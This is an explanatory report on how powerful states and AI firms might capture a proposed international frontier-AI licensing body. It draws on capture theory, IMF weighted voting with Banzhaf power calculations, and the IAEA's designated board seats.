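# How leading states and firms could capture an international AI licensing body

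## What the body would decide and what counts as capture

An international AI licensing body would be an organisation of states with the power to grant, refuse or withdraw permission to train or release frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. It could license developers itself, or it could certify the national regulators that license them. No such body exists as of December 2026, but *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 plans for new AI organisations under seven models. A licensing body would combine two of those models, coordinating national regulation and enforcing standards or restrictions.

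The permission would be worth a great deal of money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars each and later tens of billions, so a refusal, or even a few months' delay, could ruin one company's investment and let a competitor take its market. The body's decisions could also affect the military strength and tax revenue of the governments behind those companies, and their control of a technology that others depend on. These stakes create a worry about what scholars call capture, in which those who influence a regulator repeatedly steer its decisions away from its public purpose and towards their own interests. Those most likely to attempt it are licensees (developers that hold or seek a licence) and leading states (those that host frontier developers or control much of the computing power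 they need).

### One application, from threshold to renewal

No treaty sets out the stages of an AI licence, but Belfield's sketch of how national rules could develop gives a plausible order, from a notice before training to a decision on release. Suppose a company applying for a licence plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

The company needs a licence only if its training run crosses a threshold. In 2024 Belfield took 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard, five times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Regulators care about what a system can do, but they use computing power as a proxy because developers know the size of a run in advance and often learn what the system can do only after training, sometimes only after release. Somebody therefore has to set the threshold and keep moving it as hardware improves, and both tasks invite lobbying from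 opposite sides. Raising it to 5 × 10²⁶ would exempt the applicant. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would force smaller rivals to hire lawyers and test engineers, which suits a company that already employs them. Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of a developer's budget, which is believable for firms that can afford a frontier run but less so the smaller the developer.

Exemptions can be a less visible means of capture. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) exclude from their proposal whatever a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, because they expect military arms control to move slowly. But a leading state could make a project exempt by changing who signs the contract.

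The body would also set technical rules on which dangers to test for, what result is too dangerous, and how well a company must guard its model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy). Strict rules can favour powerful states and firms as easily as lax ones can. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers, and according to Belfield no company met the third in 2024. To reach the top levels, companies may need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies. Requiring the fifth level would be easy to defend on safety grounds, but it would also shut out most developers whose governments have no first-rate agency to help them.

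Then the company has to show that the run is safe enough. It might file a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as operators of nuclear power plants already do. Outside assessors review the safety case and later test the model, which requires access to it and perhaps to its weights. This is probably the easiest stage at which to distort a licensing decision. A company that picks its own evaluator, limits the hours of access or drops an awkward test can get a clean report without anyone lying. A rival state has a different interest in the testing, because an evaluator who sees how the model works can take that knowledge home. Trager and colleagues warn that states with weaker AI industries may use an international institution to discover technological secrets, as they think some did through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites.

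Once the body has the reports, it decides whether to license the model. A regulator can do more than approve or refuse, and Belfield lists several other options: ordering more tests, requiring extra safeguards at release, or sending the model back for further training on different data. Each of these takes time, which benefits competitors, so an official who favours a rival can delay a model by ordering another round of tests instead of refusing the licence. If a board of states takes the final vote, its members could also trade the licence for concessions on loans or tariffs.

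Once the body has granted a licence, it has to enforce it. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is working on, which keeps leaks small. But somebody still chooses which data centres to check and what to do when a chip fails to answer. Selective enforcement happens through those choices, as when inspectors visit one country's firms often and classify another country's incidents as minor. Renewal also puts pressure on the body, because by then banks and hospitals may rely on the model, and a refusal would hurt them as well as the licensee.

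### Licensing developers or certifying countries

Under direct licensing, international staff examine the developer and an international board issues the permit, roughly as the International Seabed Authority already does with mining contractors. Every applicant faces the same rules, at least on paper. But one office then has the power to refuse permits and holds the secrets of every frontier developer, so whoever captures that office gains both.

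Trager and colleagues chose the other design, partly to ease fears about secrets. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions and leave firms to national regulators. Its staff would check whether a country has written the international standards into its law and whether it can enforce them. Trager and colleagues borrow the enforcement check from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, which assesses countries on 11 outcomes and puts the weak ones on a grey or black list.

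Member states would punish uncertified countries through trade. They would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from those countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues add an optional requirement that, after some lead time, a state must write these bans into its own law to be certified. International enforcement normally fails because each state waits for the others to act, but under this requirement states would have to act together to avoid enforcing.

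This is ingenious and should work against a small state with a careless regulator, but it is much less convincing against a leading state. If the organisation withdrew its certificate from the United States or China, every other member would have to cut itself off from much of the world's frontier AI, and the officials writing the assessment would know that. The pressure would then fall on one finding, that a given country's regulator is good enough. A firm could also capture its home regulator, whose decisions the international certificate would then cover. Trager and colleagues do call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern", and they point to the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certifier whose environmental, social and economic chambers hold equal voting power.

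They also concede that some states may stay out unless they get more influence than others, whether through weighted voting, permanent seats or a consensus rule, which in practice favours the powerful. On this view, some inequality is necessary to have the leading states inside at all. That may well be right, but it means that the founders would knowingly build some of the means of capture into the body from the start.

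The organisation could offer to monitor firms directly in countries without enough trained staff. This would help poorer members, but international inspectors would end up mostly where there is least frontier AI to inspect. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would also work through national regulators, with access to advanced chips as the reward. States without a certified regime could not import the chips, so the few states that control chip exports would control that incentive.

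### Where the proposals stand

Heads of government cautiously took up the idea in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. When the Dutch government released the statement the next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This falls short of licensing, because nothing in the text would let the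 institution refuse anyone permission.

Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed that day. So the call for control came mostly from countries with little frontier AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for states to license frontier AI like other critical technologies, with compulsory liability insurance, and for companies to monitor and report all security incidents (Stanciuc 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). The three threats he named were catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. A captured licensing body would make the concentration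 of power worse, because those already in the lead could then shut out their competitors by law.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a softer text, which Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories included France, Britain and Japan, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but left oversight to "competent national authorities" and created no international licence. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a phrase open to wide interpretation.

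Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, with independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, 2026). States should develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). President Macron of France argued in a video message that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the same text as the declaration. The 2023 certification proposal would also use trade to secure compliance.

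*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *AI Needs an Accountability Architecture* (Karoum, 2026), published on 3 December, sets out a seven-step plan. The largest obstacle is still that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), is not opposed to oversight within the UN. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan their own standards authority (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

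### When influence becomes capture

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of the main benefits is control over who may enter the market. Stigler's example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since the board's creation in 1938. An AI licensing body would have the same power over entry.

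Stigler's theory is too loose to serve as a test for capture, because industries also profit from many good rules. Airlines, for example, benefit from passengers' trust in air safety. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture must first give an account of the public interest that others can contest. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Neither a motive nor an outcome that suits the industry is enough by itself. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good on balance. A licensing body that was only weakly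 captured would therefore be worth repairing.

Carpenter and Moss wrote about capture by industries. To cover states, the test has to allow a government as the beneficiary. This is difficult because delegates are supposed to defend national interests, and no world electorate exists to define the public interest. The best available standard is the body's founding mandate, the purposes to which every member agreed. Trager and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask for procedures that stop anyone using the organisation for "political ends outside of its mandate".

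Under this extended test, a leading state captures the body when it repeatedly obtains decisions that favour it, that the mandate does not support, and that it worked to obtain. This counts as capture even if the votes were lawful, but a single odd licence does not. Intent will be hard to prove, since every government will say that it acted for safety. The strongest evidence would usually be unequal treatment, where two applicants from different countries have similar test results but receive different licensing decisions.

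Influence alone is not capture. Two of the twelve people who wrote the 2023 certification proposal worked at Microsoft, a likely licensee. The first page lists their employer, and the argument is public, so anyone who disagrees can answer it. A regulator in such a technical field needs this kind of help. It would count as capture if a company's staff secretly drafted the body's tests and those tests then spared the company's models.

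An honest mistake can benefit the same companies that capture would. Belfield concedes that the case for rules based on computing power would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed how developers build frontier systems. If a dangerous model then fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, its developer would benefit at the public's expense, but this wouldn't be capture, because officials had chosen a reasonable threshold before the technology changed. If evaluators then asked for a lower threshold, and the companies just below the existing one persuaded friendly governments to block the change year after year, the case would meet every part of the test for capture, even though the threshold had stayed the same.

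A state and its firms do not always want the same thing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, but the US government was not among the first signatories. The firms also disagree with each other. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. In September President Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. An American delegate to a licensing body might therefore be carrying out Nvidia's wishes against Anthropic's, or neither company's. Anyone alleging capture has to identify who benefits more precisely than "the Americans".

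### The limits of comparison

No international AI licensing body exists yet, so all the evidence on how states and firms might capture one comes from institutions that lend money, inspect nuclear material, write technical standards or license seabed mining. The routes of influence look similar, but the setting differs, in some ways that could make an AI body easier to capture and in others that could make it harder.

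Belfield wrote in 2024 of regulating 5 to 10 frontier AI companies, each with one or two frontier training runs a year, which would mean 5 to 20 licence applications annually. Capture is a pattern across repeated decisions. With at most 20 cases a year, each about a model unlike the last, it would take a long time to tell favouritism from chance, and even several times as many cases would not help much. The supply chain is more concentrated still. Goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, by Belfield's count, while many steps of AI supply have only one to three companies. An industry this small can organise easily, and a regulator that offends one licensee has offended at least a tenth of the companies it regulates. However, the small number of companies also makes them easier to monitor.

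AI also changes faster than the fields that older institutions regulate. States took decades to build the nuclear regime, whereas Guterres wants an AI framework within a year. The record of older institutions is therefore most useful for understanding slow capture, which works through careers and habits. An AI body might be most vulnerable in its first months, while it is still borrowing tests and experts from the companies it regulates. Alternatively, its rules might become outdated before anyone tries to capture them.

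Secrecy is the hardest difference to allow for when comparing an AI licensing body with older institutions. A nuclear inspector can count material to see whether any is missing, but an evaluator can leave with a developer's ideas, or a thief can copy a model's weights, and the originals stay in place. Developers and their governments therefore have a sound reason to limit outsiders' access, and they can easily use the same reason to hide a lenient test. Researchers can check older institutions for bias using their published votes and budgets, whereas an AI licensing body might have to withhold the test results that would show whether it had treated two applicants alike.

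## Weighted votes and vetoes: the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Since its 1944 charter, it has used weighted voting, in which members hold different numbers of votes, usually based on their financial contributions or economic size. Trager and colleagues mention weighted voting among the concessions that might bring leading states into an AI body. The Fund's long record shows who gained from this concession and how hard it has been to reverse.

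### From quota to votes

Each of the Fund's 191 members pays in a quota, a sum of money that also decides how much the member can borrow and most of its voting power. A formula dating from 2008 guides the size of the quotas. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, set it out like this:

Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

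Each variable is the member's share of the total for all members. GDP is measured 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows vary around their trend, as a sign of how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency and similar assets. The exponent narrows the gap between large and small members. If one member's weighted total is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large.

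These seemingly technical choices affect how many votes each country gets. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, argue that the openness variable counts cross-border flows twice, which favours advanced economies, and that market exchange rates understate the weight of poorer ones. The formula is also only a guide for governments, which negotiate the actual quotas. They usually apply the formula just to newly created quotas, so old shares can persist long after the world economy has changed.

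An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota, plus a number of basic votes that is the same for every member. According to the IMF, basic votes together make up 5.502% of the total. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million special drawing rights gives it 3,007 votes. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts its total at 4,459, so it must have 1,452 basic votes. The US quota, which the IMF lists as 82,994.2 million, gives it 829,942 votes, plus the same 1,452. The United States therefore has about 16.5% of all votes, compared with 0.09% for Ethiopia. Basic votes make up about a third of Ethiopia's total but a negligible share of the US total.

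Japan has 6.14% of the IMF's votes and China 6.08%, according to Colodenco and colleagues. These shares have barely changed in eight years. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) listed them as 6.16% and 6.09%, and the United States' share as 16.53%.

### Why a share just above 15% is a veto

The Fund can approve loans and most other business by simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, but major decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes. For example, the Fund's charter requires 70% to suspend a member's voting rights and 85% to change quotas.

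A member can block a decision alone if the other members' combined votes fall short of the required majority. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, so the other members have only 83.5% and cannot pass a decision that requires 85% without it. Blocking a decision that requires 70% takes more than 30% of the votes, and the United States would have only 28.7% even with both Japan and China. Loans need only a simple majority, so the United States has no veto over them.

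No other single member can block a decision that needs 85% of the votes, though the euro countries can if they vote together. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about two-fifths of the world's people, but together they held 14.82% of quotas in the list attached to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). Their share of the votes is slightly lower because basic votes favour small members, so they need at least one more country to block such a decision.

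The United States can also veto changes to the rules that give it a veto. A new quota formula or any redistribution of quotas needs 85% of the votes. Colodenco and colleagues quote Paulo Nogueira Batista, formerly Brazil's executive director at the Fund: "veto power is used to protect veto power." They also calculate that if members applied the existing formula to all quotas at once, the US share of the votes would drop to 13.99%, below the level needed for a veto, and China's would more than double to 13.84%. The United States, which has the most to lose from this change, can therefore block it.

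The United States has been willing to accept a smaller share of the votes as long as it kept its veto. In an IMF table from 2010, its share falls from 17.023% to 16.727% and then 16.479% over successive reforms. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice to make room for new members and reduce the US financial commitment while protecting the veto. The US share of the votes is smaller than its share of the world economy, but the percentages alone don't show its influence, because nearly all the value of its share comes from being about a point and a half above the 15% veto threshold.

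### The reviews that changed no shares

The Fund's governors have to review quotas at least every five years. The last review to move shares between members was the 14th, in 2010, and it took effect only in 2016. Ranck and Smith, in *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, attribute much of the delay to the White House and Congress, which struggled for five years to agree on the package. The 15th review left shares unchanged. The Bretton Woods Project (2023), which campaigns for reform of the Fund, blames the United States alone for blocking a change.

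In December 2023 the 16th review ended with a 50% increase in every member's quota, which would leave each member's share unchanged. The increase still needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, but the United States had not. It holds about 17.4% of quotas, so the other members cannot reach 85% without it.

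As of mid-October 2026, Congress had not approved the increase. Lawder, reporting for Reuters in April, wrote that the spending bill passed in March left it out and that the request had reappeared deep in an appendix to President Trump's next budget. On 14 October the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still working to secure approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that in May the Fund's board moved the deadline for consents to 15 November. The board can extend the deadline by a simple majority, so the other members can keep the offer open for years, but they cannot complete the increase without the United States.

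The delay has occurred even though the United States has little at stake. It would keep its veto, most of the money would come from a separate crisis fund to which it has already committed, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have backed the deal. In practice, part of Congress can exercise the US veto by declining to act. A licensing body with an 85% rule would have the same weakness if its decisions needed domestic ratification. An AI company that failed to persuade the president could still lobby the appropriations committees.

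Members are supposed to redistribute shares in the 17th review, which Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques expect to end in 2028. The governors had asked for options, including a new formula, by June 2025. By April 2026 the members had settled on the Diriyah Guiding Principles, in which, according to the IMF (2026), they only "agreed to work to develop a new quota formula". The principles also call for avoiding "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, welcomed the text and asked for timely progress. According to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026), the Fund was exploring a formula in October that could raise Ethiopia's share, while the G-24 wanted protection for small members. Bessent holds that any realignment must be based on a new formula, which the United States can veto.

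There is a fair case that the United States has captured one part of the Fund's business, the setting of quotas. Members have promised more than once to bring quotas closer to countries' places in the world economy, but they have not done so. China produced 17.7% of world GDP in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2000, but its share of the votes is only about a third of that. The United States gains from the delay and has at times worked to prolong it. But Japan and several European countries would also lose votes if quotas changed, and it suits them to let the United States take the blame.

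The Congressional Research Service reports that China's dissatisfaction with its voting share at the IMF is widely thought to have contributed to its creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it holds 26.4% of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need three quarters of the votes, so China has a veto there, and the United States has never joined. An AI licensing body that never adjusted its founding voting shares could also end up with a rival, and developers could then seek licences from whichever body was easier to satisfy.

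### Votes weighted by computing power

A licensing body would probably weight votes by computing power rather than GDP, since some AI laws already use computing power to decide which developers have reporting and safety duties. Suppose five states set up such a body and divide the votes in proportion to the computing power each hosts, so that A gets 40%, B 25%, C 15%, D 12% and E 8%.

These percentages are a poor guide to power, which depends on how often a member can change a result. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). A member is critical to a group with enough votes to pass a decision if the decision would fail without that member. The Banzhaf index is the number of groups in which a member is critical, divided by the total for all members.

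| Member | Share of votes | Index if a decision needs more than 50% | Index if a decision needs 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 28.6% |
| B | 25% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| C | 15% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| D | 12% | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| E | 8% | 0% | 14.3% |

When a decision needs more than 50% of the votes, one member's vote is decisive in 24 cases, and that member is A in 12 of them. A needs only one of the other three members to reach a majority, since even A and D together have 52%. B, C and D can pass a measure against A's wishes only if all three agree. B has twice as many votes as D but no more power, because either can give A a majority and both are needed to outvote it.

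E has 8% of the votes but no power. A and E together reach only 48%, as do B, C and E, so E can never turn a losing side into a winning one. Luxembourg was in the same position from 1958 to 1972. It had one of the 17 votes in the council of the European Economic Community, where a weighted decision needed 12. Every other member had an even number of votes, so any total without Luxembourg was even, and its single vote could never raise 11 to 12.

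With 85% of the vote needed, only four groups can pass a decision: all five states, or any four that include both A and B. A and B can each block a decision alone, so they have equal power, although A has 15 points more. C, D and E also have equal power, because a decision can pass without any one of them but not without two. E had no power before and now has half as much as A, only because the required majority changed.

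Under the simple majority, A can block a licence with the support of B, C or D. Under the 85% rule, A and B can each block one alone, and any two of the smaller members can block one together. The 85% rule may seem a cautious way to govern a dangerous technology, since a doubtful model would need nearly everyone's approval.

But the same numbers apply when the body wants to take a licence away. If withdrawal also needs 85% of the votes, A can protect its own companies indefinitely once they are licensed, whatever the inspectors find. The rule is stricter on newcomers than on incumbents, which is close to what Stigler would have predicted an industry would ask for. Requiring only a simple majority for withdrawal would help, though A would still need only one ally to save its licensee.

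An expiry date changes the position more. If a licence lapses after two years unless 85% vote to renew it, a veto hurts the licensee instead of protecting it. But B could then threaten every two years to shut down A's companies, perhaps to win a concession unrelated to AI, and A would be unlikely to join on those terms. As a compromise, a small group could be allowed to suspend a licence for a few months while a broader majority decides its future, which would at least limit what anyone can extort.

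Weighting votes by computing power would also reward states for building up the capacity that the body was set up to control, a problem that GDP weights share to a lesser degree. C holds exactly 15% of the votes, just too little for a veto. If C builds data centres and moves to 16% while E slips to 7%, C gains a veto, and its index under the 85% rule rises from 14.3% to 27.3%. States would also have a reason to exaggerate their computing power when the body counted votes and to understate it during inspections.

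The index is limited too, because it treats every combination of members as equally likely, when real governments have allies. If D depends on A for chips and always votes with it, the pair has 52% and wins every simple majority vote, however B and C vote. D is also the ally A would most naturally seek. It has less than half of B's votes and would probably ask for less in return, but its support is worth exactly as much to A.

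### Influence outside the vote

The Fund decides on loans by simple majority, and its board seldom takes a formal vote. Directors usually talk until the chair judges that enough of them agree. Several studies find that the United States has quite a lot of say over who gets a loan and on what terms, though its voting share alone would give it little.

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) is the fullest attempt to explain why. In Stone's account, an organisation runs on both formal rules and informal practices. The formal rules, including the votes, reflect a broad bargain among members and govern ordinary business. The informal practices let the leading state take over when something it cares about is at stake, for instance by dealing directly with the organisation's management before the board meets. Other members put up with this because the leading state could lend the money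 itself or walk away, and the organisation would be worth less to everyone without it. In return, the leading state accepts fewer formal votes than it could demand. It also has a reason to hold back, since members will stop trusting an organisation that one state overrides too often.

The theory predicts that the leading state will exert influence only occasionally, in cases that matter to it, and that most decisions will show no sign of interference. Stone tested this on the Fund's records of who received loans, on what conditions, and whether the Fund enforced those conditions. American influence appeared mainly where the borrower was important to the United States and in serious trouble. An auditor who sampled an AI body's licensing decisions at random might find nothing wrong, because the interference would be concentrated in the two or three cases that mattered most.

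Earlier evidence comes from Strom Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999), which compared the UN votes of 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994 with America's on questions that the State Department considered important. Governments that moved towards the American position became more likely to get a loan from the Fund, and the end of the Cold War did not weaken the pattern. However, a new government that turns towards Washington may also turn towards economic policies that the Fund's staff like, and it could have earned its loan through those policies rather than its votes.

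Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a cleverer comparison in the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 seats rotate among elected countries, which serve for two years and cannot immediately stand again. A country's vote therefore becomes valuable to the great powers when its term starts and stops being valuable when the term ends, without much change in its economy. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that countries were more likely to be in a Fund programme while they sat on the Council. Their *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined the terms of up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, and found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions.

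This is the best evidence of the group, though it isn't a true experiment. Countries campaign for Council seats, and those that win may have more capable governments, which could negotiate better terms without special treatment. Relatively few of the 314 arrangements can have coincided with a Council term, so the 30% figure is based on few cases. The number of conditions is also a poor measure of how harsh they were. And the result isn't evidence of American influence specifically, because France, Britain and Japan also care about Security Council votes.

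Dreher and Nathan Jensen reached a similar result in *Independent Actor or Agent?* (2007), using 206 letters of intent (the documents in which borrowers set out their promises to the Fund) from 38 countries. Closer allies of the United States and the other large industrial countries faced fewer conditions, especially shortly before elections. The timing suggests a political motive, because a lenient loan can help a friendly government facing the voters, while an approaching election is no obvious reason for its economy to need fewer reforms.

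The United States can have this influence without instructing anyone. Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan, in *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), studied the conditions on loans from the World Bank, the Fund's sister institution, and again found milder terms for countries that voted with the United States. But they found no sign that borrowers were trading votes for American intervention. They suggest that the Bank's staff, perhaps without realising it, design programmes that their largest shareholder will like. If that is right, a ban on improper instructions would miss much of the problem in an AI body, because evaluators worried about their careers would know which results to avoid without being told.

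All this influence may still come from votes in the end, since staff may defer to the United States because it can block a quota increase. The studies of lending cannot settle this, because the country with the largest voting share is also the most powerful in other ways. China's experience at the World Bank is more helpful, because China is powerful but has relatively few votes there. The Congressional Research Service lists reports that Chinese officials stopped the publication of a World Bank report recommending reform of state-owned companies, and that they pressed staff to improve the country's rating in a leading publication. These are isolated incidents, and some rest on press reports, but they suggest that a large state can get its way with an organisation's staff without a large share of the votes.

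### The case for weighting

The usual defence of weighted voting is that those who put up the money, or bear the risk, should have the most say over it. If debtors could outvote creditors, the creditors would soon stop contributing. In an AI licensing body, A and B would be in a similar position to the creditors, because they would have to switch off their own data centres to carry out the body's decisions. If C, D and E could order this with 35% of the computing power, A and B would probably ignore the order or leave, and the body could then regulate only the states with the least computing power. Stone's argument provides a further reason for weighted voting, which is that a state that gets no recognition in the formal rules will look for influence elsewhere, where other members find it harder to see.

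The argument from risk is much weaker for AI than for lending. A creditor's potential loss at the Fund is roughly the amount it has paid in. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, a country with no data centres could suffer as badly as the country that trained it, despite having earned much less from the technology. Weighting votes by exposure to risk would therefore be closer to weighting them by population. That leaves the practical argument that the states with the chips have to be members. This is a strong reason to give A and B enough influence to make them stay, but it does not establish that either should be able to block action against its own licensee when every other member supports it.

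### What could limit the weights

Increasing basic votes is the simplest remedy. They made up 11% of all votes when the Fund began and make up 5.5% today. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques calculate that members could raise that share to 14.3% without ending the American veto. This would help most developing countries, but it would reduce the voting share of China, which is already underrepresented.

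Equal votes would have stranger effects in a small body. If the five AI states divided a fifth of the votes equally and the rest by computing power, A would have 36%, B 24%, C 16%, D 13.6% and E 10.4%. Under the simple majority, E would go from having no power to an index of 7.7%. D would have more votes than before, yet its index would fall from 16.7% to 7.7%, because A and D together would hold only 49.6%, just short of a majority. Under the 85% rule, C would gain a veto. With 150 members, most of the equal votes would go to states without frontier AI, and the result would be closer to what reformers intend. Anyone drafting such a rule should still calculate its effects for the actual members first.

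Capping each member at 15% of the votes would prevent any one state from blocking a decision that requires 85%. This cap is impossible with five members, whose votes would add up to at most 75%, but it would work in a larger body. The European Union's council has a neater rule, which requires a minority blocking a decision on grounds of population to include at least four states. If the AI body required just two states to block a decision, A and B would keep all their votes, but neither could veto a decision alone.

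Studies of the Fund's lending weaken the case for both basic votes and caps. The favours they document came through decisions on which the United States had no veto, so cutting its voting share to 14% might well not have prevented them. A cap would still be worth having, because it would stop any one state from blocking changes to the charter or protecting a licence on its own. But it would do little about a lenient evaluation if friendly staff had chosen the tests before the board became involved.

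Automatic updating holds up better, because the problem it addresses does come from the votes. If the Fund's charter had adjusted quotas every five years without needing members' approval, the United States could not have delayed the change. But someone has to choose the formula, and mechanical updating can hurt weaker countries. Colodenco and colleagues found that applying the current formula in full would take votes from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Middle East, whose economies have grown slowly. Their proposed replacement would raise the weight of GDP and compress the shares more. If votes were based on computing power, automatic updating without a cap would further strengthen the incentive to build data centres, since each new one would bring votes at the next count.

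A double majority requires both a majority of members and a majority of weighted votes. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, uses one. When its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors who have given 60% of the money. The Fund has a similar rule for changing its charter. Three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, had to accept the amendment that reformed its board, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

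In the AI example, suppose a decision needs the support of three of the five states as well as more than half of the votes. A's index falls from 50% to 33.3%, B, C and D rise to 18.5% each, and E gets 11.1%. Although A and B have 65% of the votes, they can no longer license each other's companies without a third state's support. But any three states can also block a decision to withdraw a licence, including C, D and E, which together have 35% of the votes. A double majority would therefore suit granting licences much better than withdrawing them.

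Informal influence weakens this safeguard too, though less than it weakens caps, because a leading state has to win over more governments and some will refuse. But every member counts equally, including those whose votes are easiest to buy. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland's results suggest that great powers have used loans from one organisation to win votes in another. A small country with no AI industry might reasonably decide that cheaper credit or a shipment of advanced chips was worth more than a vote on a foreign model.

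## Seats reserved for the most advanced states: the International Atomic Energy Agency

Every member of the IAEA's governing board has one vote, but the leading states almost never leave the board. They hold designated seats, which states receive for their technological advancement rather than through general election. People who propose an AI licensing body often take the IAEA as their model, and reserving seats for the states "most advanced in AI" would be an obvious feature to copy.

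### How Article VI fills the Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, two bodies choose the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board acts first, at least 60 days before the annual General Conference of all member states (now about 180). It designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes the production of uranium and thorium. The Statute divides the world into eight regions, and the Board also designates the most advanced member from any region not represented among the ten. In practice, the Board designates 13 members in total.

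The General Conference elects the other 22, most of them under fixed regional quotas. Elected members serve for two years and cannot stand for the following term. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again every year.

The designated members for 2025–26 are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024) lists twelve of them as designated members for the previous year. The Netherlands replaced Belgium, which stayed on the Board because the General Conference elected it to an ordinary seat in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025).

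The Board proposes the Agency's budget, recommends new members and appoints the Director General, subject to the General Conference's approval. Its most sensitive task is responding when inspectors report that a state has broken its commitments. It calls on the state to correct the breach, reports the case to the UN Security Council, and can suspend the Agency's help. On 10 June 2026, for example, it adopted a resolution on safeguards in Iran (IAEA, 2026).

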